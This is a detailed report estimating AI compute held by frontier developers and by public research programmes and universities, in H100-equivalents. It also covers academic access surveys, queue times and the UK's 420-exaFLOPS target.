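SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate, because nearly all its chips were on two campuses, Colossus 1 and 2, and its parent SpaceX has described both in public filings. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-generation GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells, together worth about 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had at least its first batch of 110,000 Blackwells, worth another 278,000. Epoch AI adds about 60,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented capacity, based on costs listed in SpaceX's accounts and a contract with Oracle.

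The chip counts are fairly firm, but the opening dates are uncertain. A second batch of 110,000 Blackwells came online by April 2026, and Epoch AI's model gives a one-in-three chance that some of them were running by the start of 2026. The resulting estimate is 635,000 H100e, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000. Epoch AI's launch announcement, published a few days after the database was first released, gave 615,000 for the same date, with an interval from 551,000 to 700,000. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than the width of either interval.

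The table puts all five together, with the estimates for the end of 2024, which use thinner evidence.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Unclear what its gigawatts include |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Guessed share of Google's chips |
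| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Power figure from a rival |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Opening date of new chips |

Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute than Anthropic, even though their intervals overlap, because OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money and had a much larger cloud bill. It is uncertain whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

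### Chips owned and chips used

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. This total is easy to confuse with the hyperscalers' 71 percent of the world's AI compute, which is about 14 million H100e.

Many chips are in both figures, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the compute it used.

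The owners' figures also have weaknesses. Epoch AI (2026) builds them from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, and assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. The figures count chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone can use them, and the buyer on record may be a company that assembles servers.

That delay affects the frontier developers' estimated share of the world's running compute. At the end of 2025, the five developers had about 38 percent if the delay is three months and 51 percent if it is six. The higher figure is probably too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which depend on how quickly their parent companies install chips. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's running compute.

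The 6.1 million, which counts chips by user, is the figure to set beside the compute of outside researchers.

### Research, training and customers

Even the 6.1 million includes a lot of compute that isn't used for research. OpenAI is the best documented case. Epoch AI found that its reported spending for 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research item spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI puts total research and development spending that year at about $5 billion. With inference, that comes to $6.8 billion, which matches the cloud bill in the spending method, so research and development accounted for nearly three-quarters of the bill.

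Only about $500 million of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest, about nine times as much, went to smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. This work most resembles what outside researchers do.

Half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, about 900,000 H100e, did not go to inference. Epoch AI says a company with a million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

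Anthropic uses a larger share of its compute for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. If Anthropic divided its chips in roughly the same way at the end of 2025, more than 600,000 H100e were being used for research.

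Google publishes no such split, but Epoch AI gets a rough figure from "Alphabet-level activities," a line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on this in 2025 and says that most of it is shared AI research and development. OpenAI's whole research and development budget that year was about $19 billion. Google's chips cost it less per hour, so a similar budget could pay for more of them, and Epoch AI suggests that DeepMind used around a million H100e for research. This is weak evidence because the line also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

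That leaves OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with perhaps 2.5 million H100e for research and development at the end of 2025, out of about 4.5 million in total. Epoch AI has no comparable estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI. Companies can move chips between uses, so the research half is better treated as a typical share than a fixed one. Safety research gets some part of that share, but estimating how much requires different evidence.

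### What changed in 2026

The end-of-2025 figures were out of date within months. Epoch AI has no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but the power and spending methods can both give a rough one for OpenAI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price that fits the 2025 figures, $50 billion would rent an average of 3.4 million H100e over the year. If the fleet started at 1.74 million and grew at a constant percentage rate, it would have to reach about 5.7 million by the end of the year to average that much. At $2.35, the March 2026 price for a one-year H100 contract, the average would be 2.4 million and the fleet would end the year at about 3.3 million.

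Estimating from power gives a figure near the upper end of the range. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If everything OpenAI added in 2026 were GB200s, it would finish the year with 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, and any newer chips would raise that. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. About 6 million is a reasonable guess, but it depends on forecasts, and the data centres may open late.

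Anthropic's growth is easier to trace to specific sites. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (about 280,000 H100e), and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The Rainier campus in Indiana grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding these to the estimate for the end of 2025 gives about 1.7 million H100e by mid-2026, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 or any new capacity from Google, CoreWeave or Amazon's other sites.

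The spending method works badly for Anthropic in 2026 because it assumes that the company pays ordinary rental prices, and its deal with SpaceX suggests otherwise. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Forlini, and about $3.3 billion in the first, based on the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If Colossus 1 were all it got from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, it would be paying about $6 per H100e-hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes some of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium. At the full monthly rate, the SpaceX contract alone would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, two-thirds of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter.

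A parent company's fleet can grow while the amount left for its own AI laboratory shrinks, as has happened at SpaceXAI. After Anthropic's rental, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e left in mid-2026. Google's rental from SpaceX, which began in October, would reduce that to about 800,000 without further expansion, and Reflection AI, a startup, is also renting computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month. SpaceX is still building, and Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 alone will reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

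There are no later estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, only signs that their suppliers are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than Epoch AI thinks DeepMind had in total nine months earlier. But Google also rents out TPUs, and Broadcom planned to begin selling them directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so DeepMind's share of that quarter's shipments is unknown.

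Newer deals run into the tens of gigawatts, and a careless reader could mistake them for capacity:

- OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as reported in Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. In November it signed for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.
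- OpenAI's long-term target for compute spending rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in a July presentation to investors, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports.
- Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

Totals for Anthropic's commitments also vary, probably because they cover different sets of contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted $517 billion. A Russian summary of that reporting, ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), equates this to 14.8 gigawatts, on top of 1 to 2 gigawatts reserved earlier. Using Anthropic's stock market filing, Forlini counts $542 to $567 billion of future commitments, while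 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as committing the company to roughly $800 billion.

None of these totals belongs in an estimate of what Anthropic has now. The 14.8 gigawatts is more than ten times Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, and some of the contracts in the filing don't start until 2028 or later. The end-of-2025 figures are still the safest for a comparison, and the 2026 estimates show the direction of change since then.

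## Counting the compute of public research programmes

Unlike frontier developers, public programmes usually disclose their installed capacity, but few publish the total GPU-hours they award. CSET estimated both quantities for the same American machines in 2024, and the results differ by a factor of almost 40.

### The NAIRR pilot in 2024

By April 2024, federal laboratories and university centres had contributed six computing resources to the NAIRR pilot. CSET calculated their combined speed as 3.77 exaFLOPS for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with about 27,500 GPUs, supplied 87.5 percent of that. Two university machines, Frontera and Delta, supplied 4.5 and 4 percent, and three smaller resources supplied the rest. Frontera's share overstates its use for AI, because it has more than 17,000 CPUs and only 360 GPUs.

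CSET's figure of about 5,000 H100s fits the slower PCIe version of the chip, so the table below also gives each result for the SXM version. The dense speeds in the table are half the speeds with sparsity listed in Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a hardware guide for university users.

CSET then worked out how much of this capacity AI projects had received. For each award, it multiplied the hours by the speed of one GPU or one node on that machine. The awards came to 3.2 yottaFLOP, which is a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations and not a speed. The conversion to H100-hours is:

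H100-hours = operations allocated ÷ (speed of one H100 × 3,600 seconds)

| | H100 PCIe | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 756.5 teraFLOPS | 989.5 teraFLOPS |
| Installed: 3.77 exaFLOPS | about 5,000 H100s | about 3,800 H100s |
| Allocated: 3.2 yottaFLOP | 1.17 million H100-hours | 0.90 million H100-hours |
| Allocated, as H100s running all year | 134 | 103 |
| Allocated share of a full year's capacity | 2.7% | 2.7% |

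The choice of H100 version changes each estimate by about 30 percent, except in the last row, where the H100 speed cancels out. The 2.7 percent figure is more useful for anyone studying public supercomputers. Many of the pilot's machines were already nearly full with other science before NAIRR existed, and AI projects got short periods on them.

Three things could raise the allocated figure. CSET left out 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours awarded because they weren't tied to a particular machine. If those hours provided as much compute on average as the rest, the total would be about 29 percent higher, at roughly 170 H100s on the PCIe basis. CSET also took the awards from a list it consulted in June 2024, five months after the launch, so a full year might have brought more. Finally, the estimate covers only the six public resources and excludes computing that companies donated.

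A simple check shows that the units are right. The 2.55 million awarded hours that CSET converted average about 350 teraFLOPS, nearly three times the speed of a Summit GPU, which is believable for a mixture of single-GPU and whole-node hours. Treating all 3.3 million hours as H100-hours would have given 377 H100s running all year, almost three times too many.

The pilot could support larger experiments than its yearly average suggests. To qualify for Summit, a project had to need at least a fifth of the machine, or about 670 H100e. One project of that size running continuously would have used the entire 3.2 yottaFLOP allocation in eight weeks. CSET judged the allocation large enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but too small to train GPT-4.

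Summit was due to shut down in October 2024 and has since closed. The other five resources had about 0.47 exaFLOPS between them, or 480 H100e on the SXM basis. The figure of 5,000 H100s for NAIRR is therefore out of date, because Summit accounted for most of it.

### NAIRR since the pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads NAIRR with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits. Since Summit closed, the private partners' contributions have probably changed the programme's size more than any federal machine has. For example, NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would give one million H100-hours. That equals 114 H100s running for a year, about as much compute as all the awards in CSET's 2024 estimate.

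Other donors pledged cloud computing by dollar value rather than in hours. Nvidia offered $24 million of time on DGX Cloud, and Microsoft offered $20 million in Azure credits. At $3 per H100-hour, the price on a one-year contract in 2023, the combined $44 million would buy 14.7 million H100-hours, enough to run about 840 H100s throughout the two-year pilot. The real number is probably lower, because donors tend to value gifts at their own list prices, which can be far above what a large customer pays, and researchers can spend Azure credits on storage or access to OpenAI's models. Both figures are also pledges, and researchers may not have used the full amounts.

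Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, offered access to systems with up to four exaFLOPS of "AI compute." This offer can't be included in a total because it specifies neither the precision nor the number of hours, though the figure looks larger than CSET's estimate for the entire pilot.

The public machines, the Voltage Park gift and the credits together supplied roughly 150 to 1,100 H100s running all year during the pilot. The low end assumes that researchers used none of the credits, and the high end assumes that they used all of them at $3 an hour. Federal machines that joined after April 2024 would raise both ends.

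NSF's published measures of the programme are mostly counts of people and projects, which vary from page to page. One NSF page lists more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, while a later NSF announcement lists over 800 projects. Allen and Taufer's figure of about 900 includes educators. If 800 projects had shared 17 million H100-hours, a generous estimate of the pilot's total, each would have received about 21,000 H100-hours, enough to run two or three H100s for a year.

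The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is now making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure. In September 2026 NSF set up an operations centre to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center received the five-year, $35 million award and will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The operations centre will build a single national portal, help users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing.

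The award pays for operations and coordination and excludes purchases of infrastructure such as chips, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals. The centre therefore adds nothing to an H100e count, although $7 million a year would rent about 340 H100s at the March 2026 contract price. NAIRR's capacity in late 2026 consists of what its partners make available that year, and NSF has announced no total in chips or hours. The 2024 pilot is the latest version of the programme for which anyone has calculated a total.

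### Isambard-AI and Zenith

The British programme, AIRR, is easier to measure because most of it is one machine. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each counted as one H100e, and could supply at most 47.7 million H100-hours a year.

That count can also be used to work out what the British government means by an "AI exaFLOPS." *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), a paper by members of the team that built the machine, puts the machine's speed at over 21 exaFLOPS for 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing 21 exaFLOPS by 5,448 chips gives about 3,850 teraFLOPS per chip, which is close to an H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity and nearly twice its dense speed. The 21 exaFLOPS must therefore include sparsity.

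Isambard-AI counts as only 168 H100e at the end of 2024, because researchers then had access to just a first phase of 168 chips. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the full system to be in production by that date, but it started taking ordinary users in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe Isambard-AI as a thirtyfold increase in the UK's AI performance, which implies an earlier total of about 180 H100e.

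The hardware and its modular data centre cost over £200 million, and power and staff for the expected five to six years of service bring the total to over £300 million. Over that time the machine could supply 239 to 286 million H100-hours, at £1.05 to £1.26 each. Even if a fifth of the hours went unused, each hour used would cost under £1.60, below the $2.35 per hour charged on a one-year H100 contract in March 2026. Owning a busy machine seems to have been a good deal for the government, though it committed the country to using 2023 chips for the rest of the decade.

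The second machine's compute is harder to estimate. Until this year the machine was Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* gives a combined 23 AI exaFLOPS for Dawn and Isambard-AI, and subtracting Isambard-AI's share leaves about 2 for Dawn. That is between 500 and 1,000 H100e, depending on whether Dawn's figure includes a doubling for sparsity.

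Zenith, also at Cambridge, has replaced Dawn in the standard application routes. It opened for early access in August 2026 and has eight AMD MI355X GPUs in each node, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The guide doesn't give the number of nodes, but an entry in TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, allows an estimate. In June 2026 TOP500 listed a Cambridge system with this chip and 156,672 cores. A node with two 64-core processors and eight GPUs of 256 compute units each has 2,176 cores by TOP500's method, so the system has 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs.

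If an MI355X provides about as much compute as a Blackwell GPU, its Nvidia contemporary, those 576 GPUs come to roughly 1,450 H100e. But TOP500 lists two adjacent Cambridge systems of this type, and one of them may be Sunrise, a separate machine for fusion research. Zenith could be either system, or part of a larger installation. In *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, the UK government promised a sixfold increase in AIRR's Cambridge capacity for £36 million. If Dawn had 500 to 1,000 H100e, that would mean 3,000 to 6,000. The listed system is much smaller, so either it is only part of Zenith or the government measured the increase in a way that favours newer chips. A range of 1,400 to 3,000 H100e is reasonable until Cambridge publishes a chip count.

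AIRR therefore has roughly 7,000 to 8,500 H100e at the end of 2026, excluding Dawn. The programme is also starting to rent compute, and a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes a cloud contract worth up to £250 million over up to four years. Spread evenly over four years, the maximum is £62.5 million a year, which would rent just under 4,000 H100s, assuming the March contract price is equivalent to £1.80 an hour. The contract also has to pay for storage and a managed service, so the number would be smaller.

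### Who can use AIRR, and for how long

Limits on individual awards show how much of the installed capacity a researcher can use. The table converts each route's limit into the number of GPUs a project could use continuously throughout its duration.

| Route | Main users | GPU-hours per project | Duration | GPUs running throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and tests | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to 5 |
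| Rapid Access | Small firms | up to 20,000 | 3 months | up to 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| Earlier AI for Science call | Research in government priority fields | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 46 to 228 |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | Research in government priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |

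The first three rows come from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the fourth from the funding agency UKRI, and the last from the UK government's *AI open access call*. The smaller awards now cover both Isambard-AI and Zenith, according to UKRI's notice for the Gateway route, but a GPU-hour on Zenith probably provides about two and a half times as much computation as one on Isambard-AI. A Gateway project that used all of its 10,000 hours on Zenith would get the equivalent of roughly 25,000 H100-hours.

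The AI Open Access call offered 8 million GPU-hours, all on Isambard-AI. That is 17 percent of the machine's yearly maximum, or 913 H100s running all year. Those hours could support 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum size. Applicants review one another's proposals, then the organisers sort the proposals into three tiers and use a partial lottery to choose among those of similar quality. Successful applicants receive computing time but no money, and the government may pause their access if an urgent national need arises.

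The call's priority fields are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Safety research is not among them, so an academic who wanted to study deception in language models would have had to argue that the work counted as AI for scientific discovery. The earlier AI for Science call also had 8 million hours, spread across Isambard-AI and Dawn. If both calls fell within a single year, they would have used at most about a third of Isambard-AI's maximum for that year.

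Much of the rest is reserved. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), guarantees dedicated time to AISI and to the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body with up to £500 million to back British AI companies. DSIT has not published the size of either share, so we can't calculate how much of Isambard-AI is open to academics by subtraction, and the sizes of the calls are better evidence.

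### How far demand exceeds supply

The clearest sign of excess demand comes from start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. That is more than 1.4 times the 47.7 million GPU-hours Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran continuously and nobody else used the machine.

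An oversubscription rate is the hours requested divided by the hours on offer to those applicants. Sovereign AI has published only the hours requested, so the 1.4 is not an oversubscription rate. If start-ups had a tenth of Isambard-AI, a share made up for illustration, they would have asked for about 14 times what was available, or 7 times after the doubling that Sovereign AI announced in June. The requests may also be spread over projects lasting more than a year.

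Requests for free computing are an unreliable measure of need. Applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for too much, and the average request here was about 335,000 GPU-hours, or 38 GPUs running for a year. But requests can also understate need. DSIT's roadmap describes British research systems as "routinely oversubscribed" and reports that some researchers respond by going elsewhere or scaling down their plans, so the figures don't include their full needs.

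Compute is also scarce on smaller British systems. UKRI's *Access to High Performance Computing* (2025) offered 175,000 GPU-hours a quarter on Baskerville, a university machine, to researchers in any field whose work needs GPUs. That is equivalent to 80 GPUs running continuously. Past winners had received between 5,000 and 100,000 hours a quarter, so two awards of the largest size would use up the quarter's allocation.

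### The 420-exaFLOPS target

DSIT plans to expand AIRR from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. Its roadmap doesn't give the numerical precision, but the 21 matches Isambard-AI's 8-bit speed with sparsity, so the 420 probably uses the same measure. If so, the target is about 106,000 H100e.

| What the 420 exaFLOPS counts | Equivalent in H100e |
|---|---|
| 8-bit with sparsity, as for Isambard-AI | about 106,000 |
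| 8-bit, dense | about 212,000 |
| 4-bit with sparsity | about 53,000 |

The last row matters because newer chips can do 4-bit arithmetic at roughly twice the 8-bit speed, and suppliers have an incentive to advertise the larger number. A future government could accurately announce that it had reached 420 AI exaFLOPS with half the expected hardware.

The main machine planned so far would not reach the target with today's chips. In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), DSIT invites organisations to host a £750 million supercomputer that would draw 20 to 30 megawatts. It would open partly in early 2028 and fully in the 2029–30 financial year. If it used Nvidia's GB200 chips, which provide about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, it would have 24,000 to 36,000 H100e. With the existing machines and the cloud contract, AIRR would have a total of 35,000 to 49,000 H100e.

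Better chips could close the gap. To supply the remaining 95,000 or so H100e from 30 megawatts, the machine would need chips about 2.6 times as efficient as the GB200. Two more generations with efficiency gains like that from the H100 to the GB200 would be enough, and could plausibly arrive by 2030. However, the government has set aside £400 million of the budget for specialised inference hardware, and H100e is a poor measure of such chips. That leaves only £350 million for conventional hardware and the building.

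DSIT is also spending up to £750 million on a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it expects to open in 2027. That machine will mainly serve modelling and simulation, with AI as a secondary use, so it doesn't belong in an AIRR total.

### Europe and the US Department of Energy

The largest public supercomputers in Europe and America are much bigger than Isambard-AI, but AI researchers get only part of their capacity. Converting their TOP500 figures also takes some care, because the list ranks machines by their achieved speed on a test that uses 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI.

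EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and other European states, funds part of the continent's largest machines and allocates time on the share it funds. The biggest is JUPITER, in Germany, which uses the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI. JUPITER is one of five systems on the TOP500 list with more than one exaFLOPS, and the only one in Europe. Isambard-AI reaches around 200 petaFLOPS on ordinary scientific work and has a peak of about 250. Scaling up from those two figures suggests that JUPITER has between 22,000 and 27,000 chips, about four to five times as many as Isambard-AI.

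The method works here only because both machines have the same chip. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks a Chinese machine, LineShine, first at 2.198 exaFLOPS. Scaling from Isambard-AI would give LineShine about 60,000 H100e, although it contains no accelerators. LineShine ran only 3.6 times faster than its ranked speed on a test that allows lower precision, whereas Isambard-AI's advertised AI speed is about 100 times its scientific speed.

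JUPITER's time is split between EuroHPC and Germany, which both award it for simulation as well as AI. LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, also serves both uses, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. EuroHPC is adding "AI factories," which combine AI supercomputers with data and technical help, mainly for start-ups and researchers. British researchers can apply too, because the UK is a EuroHPC member. If, hypothetically, a tenth of JUPITER's time went to academic AI research, that would equal 2,200 to 2,700 H100s running all year, more than Britain's two large calls combined. Finding the actual share would require adding up the individual awards in the project lists, as CSET did for NAIRR.

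The US Department of Energy owns the country's largest public machines. El Capitan, second in the ranking at 1.809 exaFLOPS, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose main job is maintaining nuclear weapons, so almost none of the machine is open to university AI research. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, is open to outside scientists, who compete for time with projects on fusion, climate and materials. If a machine equivalent to 27,000 H100s gave AI projects the same 2.7 percent share as NAIRR's first machines did, it would supply the equivalent of about 730 H100s running all year.

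Oak Ridge is also getting Lux, a machine designed for AI that uses the same MI355X chips as Zenith. According to Jon Peddie Research, it was due to begin deployment in 2026. Lux would count as installed public compute, but as academic compute only when the department awards time on it to university projects. The same applies to NSF's State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a programme to widen regional access to computing with money from governments, industry and charities. France's first exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is still being built.

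### Adding the programmes together

A total of public compute can easily include the same chips twice. Start-ups, AISI and academics all share Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips. Summit and the UK's 2026 calls belong to different years and should not be added together. A British project that wins time on JUPITER counts once, under EuroHPC.

| Programme | Installed capacity (H100e) | Documented supply to outside AI projects | H100s running all year |
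|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, public machines, 2024 | 3,800 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-hours | 100 to 130 |
| NAIRR pilot with donations, yearly average | not known | 1.3 to 9.4 million H100-hours | 150 to 1,100 |
| AIRR, one or both large calls | 7,000 to 8,500 | 8 to 16 million GPU-hours | 900 to 1,800 |
| JUPITER | 22,000 to 27,000 | not totalled | unknown |

The American and British programmes (second and third rows) supply roughly 1,000 to 3,000 H100s running all year. The upper half of that range depends on donated credits whose use nobody has reported and on two British calls falling in the same year. This compute supports AI research of every kind, including projects that use AI to study proteins or fusion plasmas, and some of it goes to companies.

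## Measuring what a university researcher can use

Dividing the 1,000 to 3,000 H100s that the American and British programmes supply by the number of researchers would not show what each researcher can run. The total leaves out the machines that universities buy, which most academics rely on. Use of national machines is also uneven across universities. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of the users of national machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A yearly total also doesn't show how many chips a group can run at once.

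Four measures come closer to what a researcher can do:

- GPUs per researcher, which is the size of a cluster divided by the number of people who use it.
- The longest job allowed. Most clusters stop a job after a fixed time, often two or three days. A researcher can save a training run's progress and resubmit it, but then it has to queue again.
- Waiting time, from submitting a job to its start.
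- The largest number of linked GPUs, meaning the most chips that one job can use with fast connections between them. This limits the size of model a group can train.

Of these measures, GPUs per researcher is the easiest to calculate but also the easiest to misread. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports a 2024 average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one GPU for every three people. An American university cluster with 319 GPUs had 150 users over ten days in the same year, or about two GPUs per person. Much of the difference probably comes from who counts as a user, since fewer people use a cluster in ten days than in a year, and some people who use a university's computers never use a GPU.

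### Surveys of academics

The survey that people still quote is *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which asked academic AI researchers over three weeks in April 2024 which GPUs they could use for a single project and for how long. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60 percent of them PhD students. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s. For 41 percent, the university's cluster could not run a job across more than one server.

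About 85 percent of the researchers surveyed had no budget for cloud computing because buying hardware was much less expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years.

"Four GPUs" can mean very different amounts of compute. Four A100s equal about 1.3 H100e. Four RTX 3090s, a desktop card popular among the respondents, equal about 0.3 at the speed Khandelwal and colleagues list. One professor at a liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster.

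The sample could be biased in either direction. Khandelwal and colleagues found respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared between universities, which favours well-connected research groups. But people who are short of GPUs have more reason to answer a survey about GPUs, and two-thirds of respondents rated their access at three out of five or lower. With only 50 replies, the 85 percent figure would be uncertain by about ten percentage points in each direction even if the sample were random.

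Allen and Taufer were still citing these results in November 2026. Newer evidence comes mostly from researchers who have published papers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues used university email lists and social media to survey 229 first authors of 312 papers about large general-purpose models. They also searched 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 for hardware details. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. This sample probably overstates what academics can use, since it includes some industry researchers and excludes anyone who abandoned a project for lack of compute.

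Hao and colleagues also found a bias in the opposite direction. For 140 papers, they could compare the published GPU count with the author's answer. The author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46 percent of cases and fewer in 15 percent. Some respondents explained that they had run experiments that were left out of the final version. Counts taken from papers therefore tend to be too low.

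Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, relied on published counts alone, but with a much larger sample of 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of these, 5,360 gave both the model and the number of GPUs. The median combined peak speed of a paper's GPUs rose from about 91 teraFLOPS in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, which is exactly the speed of four A100s, or 1.26 H100e. Only 11.7 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a count used nine or more GPUs, which is more than a standard eight-GPU server holds. The sample includes papers with industry authors, which reported more capacity, so the median for purely academic work may be lower.

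All three sources give a figure of about four GPUs, although one measures what people could use, another what they did use and the third what they reported. The figure may reflect the design of servers as much as researchers' needs. The Australian study found that universities there were converging on four GPUs per server, and a job that stays inside one server avoids the slow links between machines.

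None of the three studies looked at safety researchers separately. The closest category, security in Hao and colleagues' study, includes work on making models robust to attack. Security papers had a lower median GPU count than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Waiting for chips

Surveys measure queue times poorly because people remember the worst waits. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) measured queue times directly on the 319-GPU cluster. Its GPUs are all A100s, which together equal about 100 H100e. Over ten days in autumn 2024, the cluster's 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs.

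A simple formula shows what that does to a researcher who runs one job after another:

Average GPUs in use = GPUs per job × running time ÷ (running time + waiting time)

With eight-hour jobs on one GPU and a two-hour wait, the average is 0.8 GPUs. If the same researcher requests four GPUs for each eight-hour job and waits two days each time, the average falls to 0.57. Four GPUs are worth the wait only for longer jobs, such as a two-day job, which averages two GPUs with the same two-day wait. Users can reduce this effect by keeping several jobs in the queue at once, but 95 percent of the jobs on this cluster were for a single GPU.

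Although queues were long, jobs across the cluster used only 29 percent of the GPUs' computing units on average, and half of all jobs averaged under 5 percent. Sheinberg and colleagues argue that letting several jobs share a GPU would recover much of the lost capacity. If so, some of the shortage on campuses comes from how GPUs are managed, and buying more chips won't fix that part.

The 29 percent measures how much of each chip a job uses, not how often the chip is running a job, so it can't be used as the utilisation figure in the earlier formula for annual GPU-hours.

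Most of this cluster's time also went to other sciences. Chemistry and chemical and biological engineering reserved 61 percent of the GPU time, while computer science reserved 4.9 percent.

### What universities own

The table lists some of the better-equipped American clusters, converted at the rates used earlier.

| Cluster | Date | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, HAI cluster | Autumn 2024 | 40 H100 | 40 |
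| Stanford, Marlowe | Opened January 2025 | 248 H100 | 248 |
| New York, Empire AI Alpha | Online October 2024 | 144 H100, 48 H200 | 192 |
| New York, Empire AI Beta | Fully online August 2026 | 288 Blackwell | about 730 |
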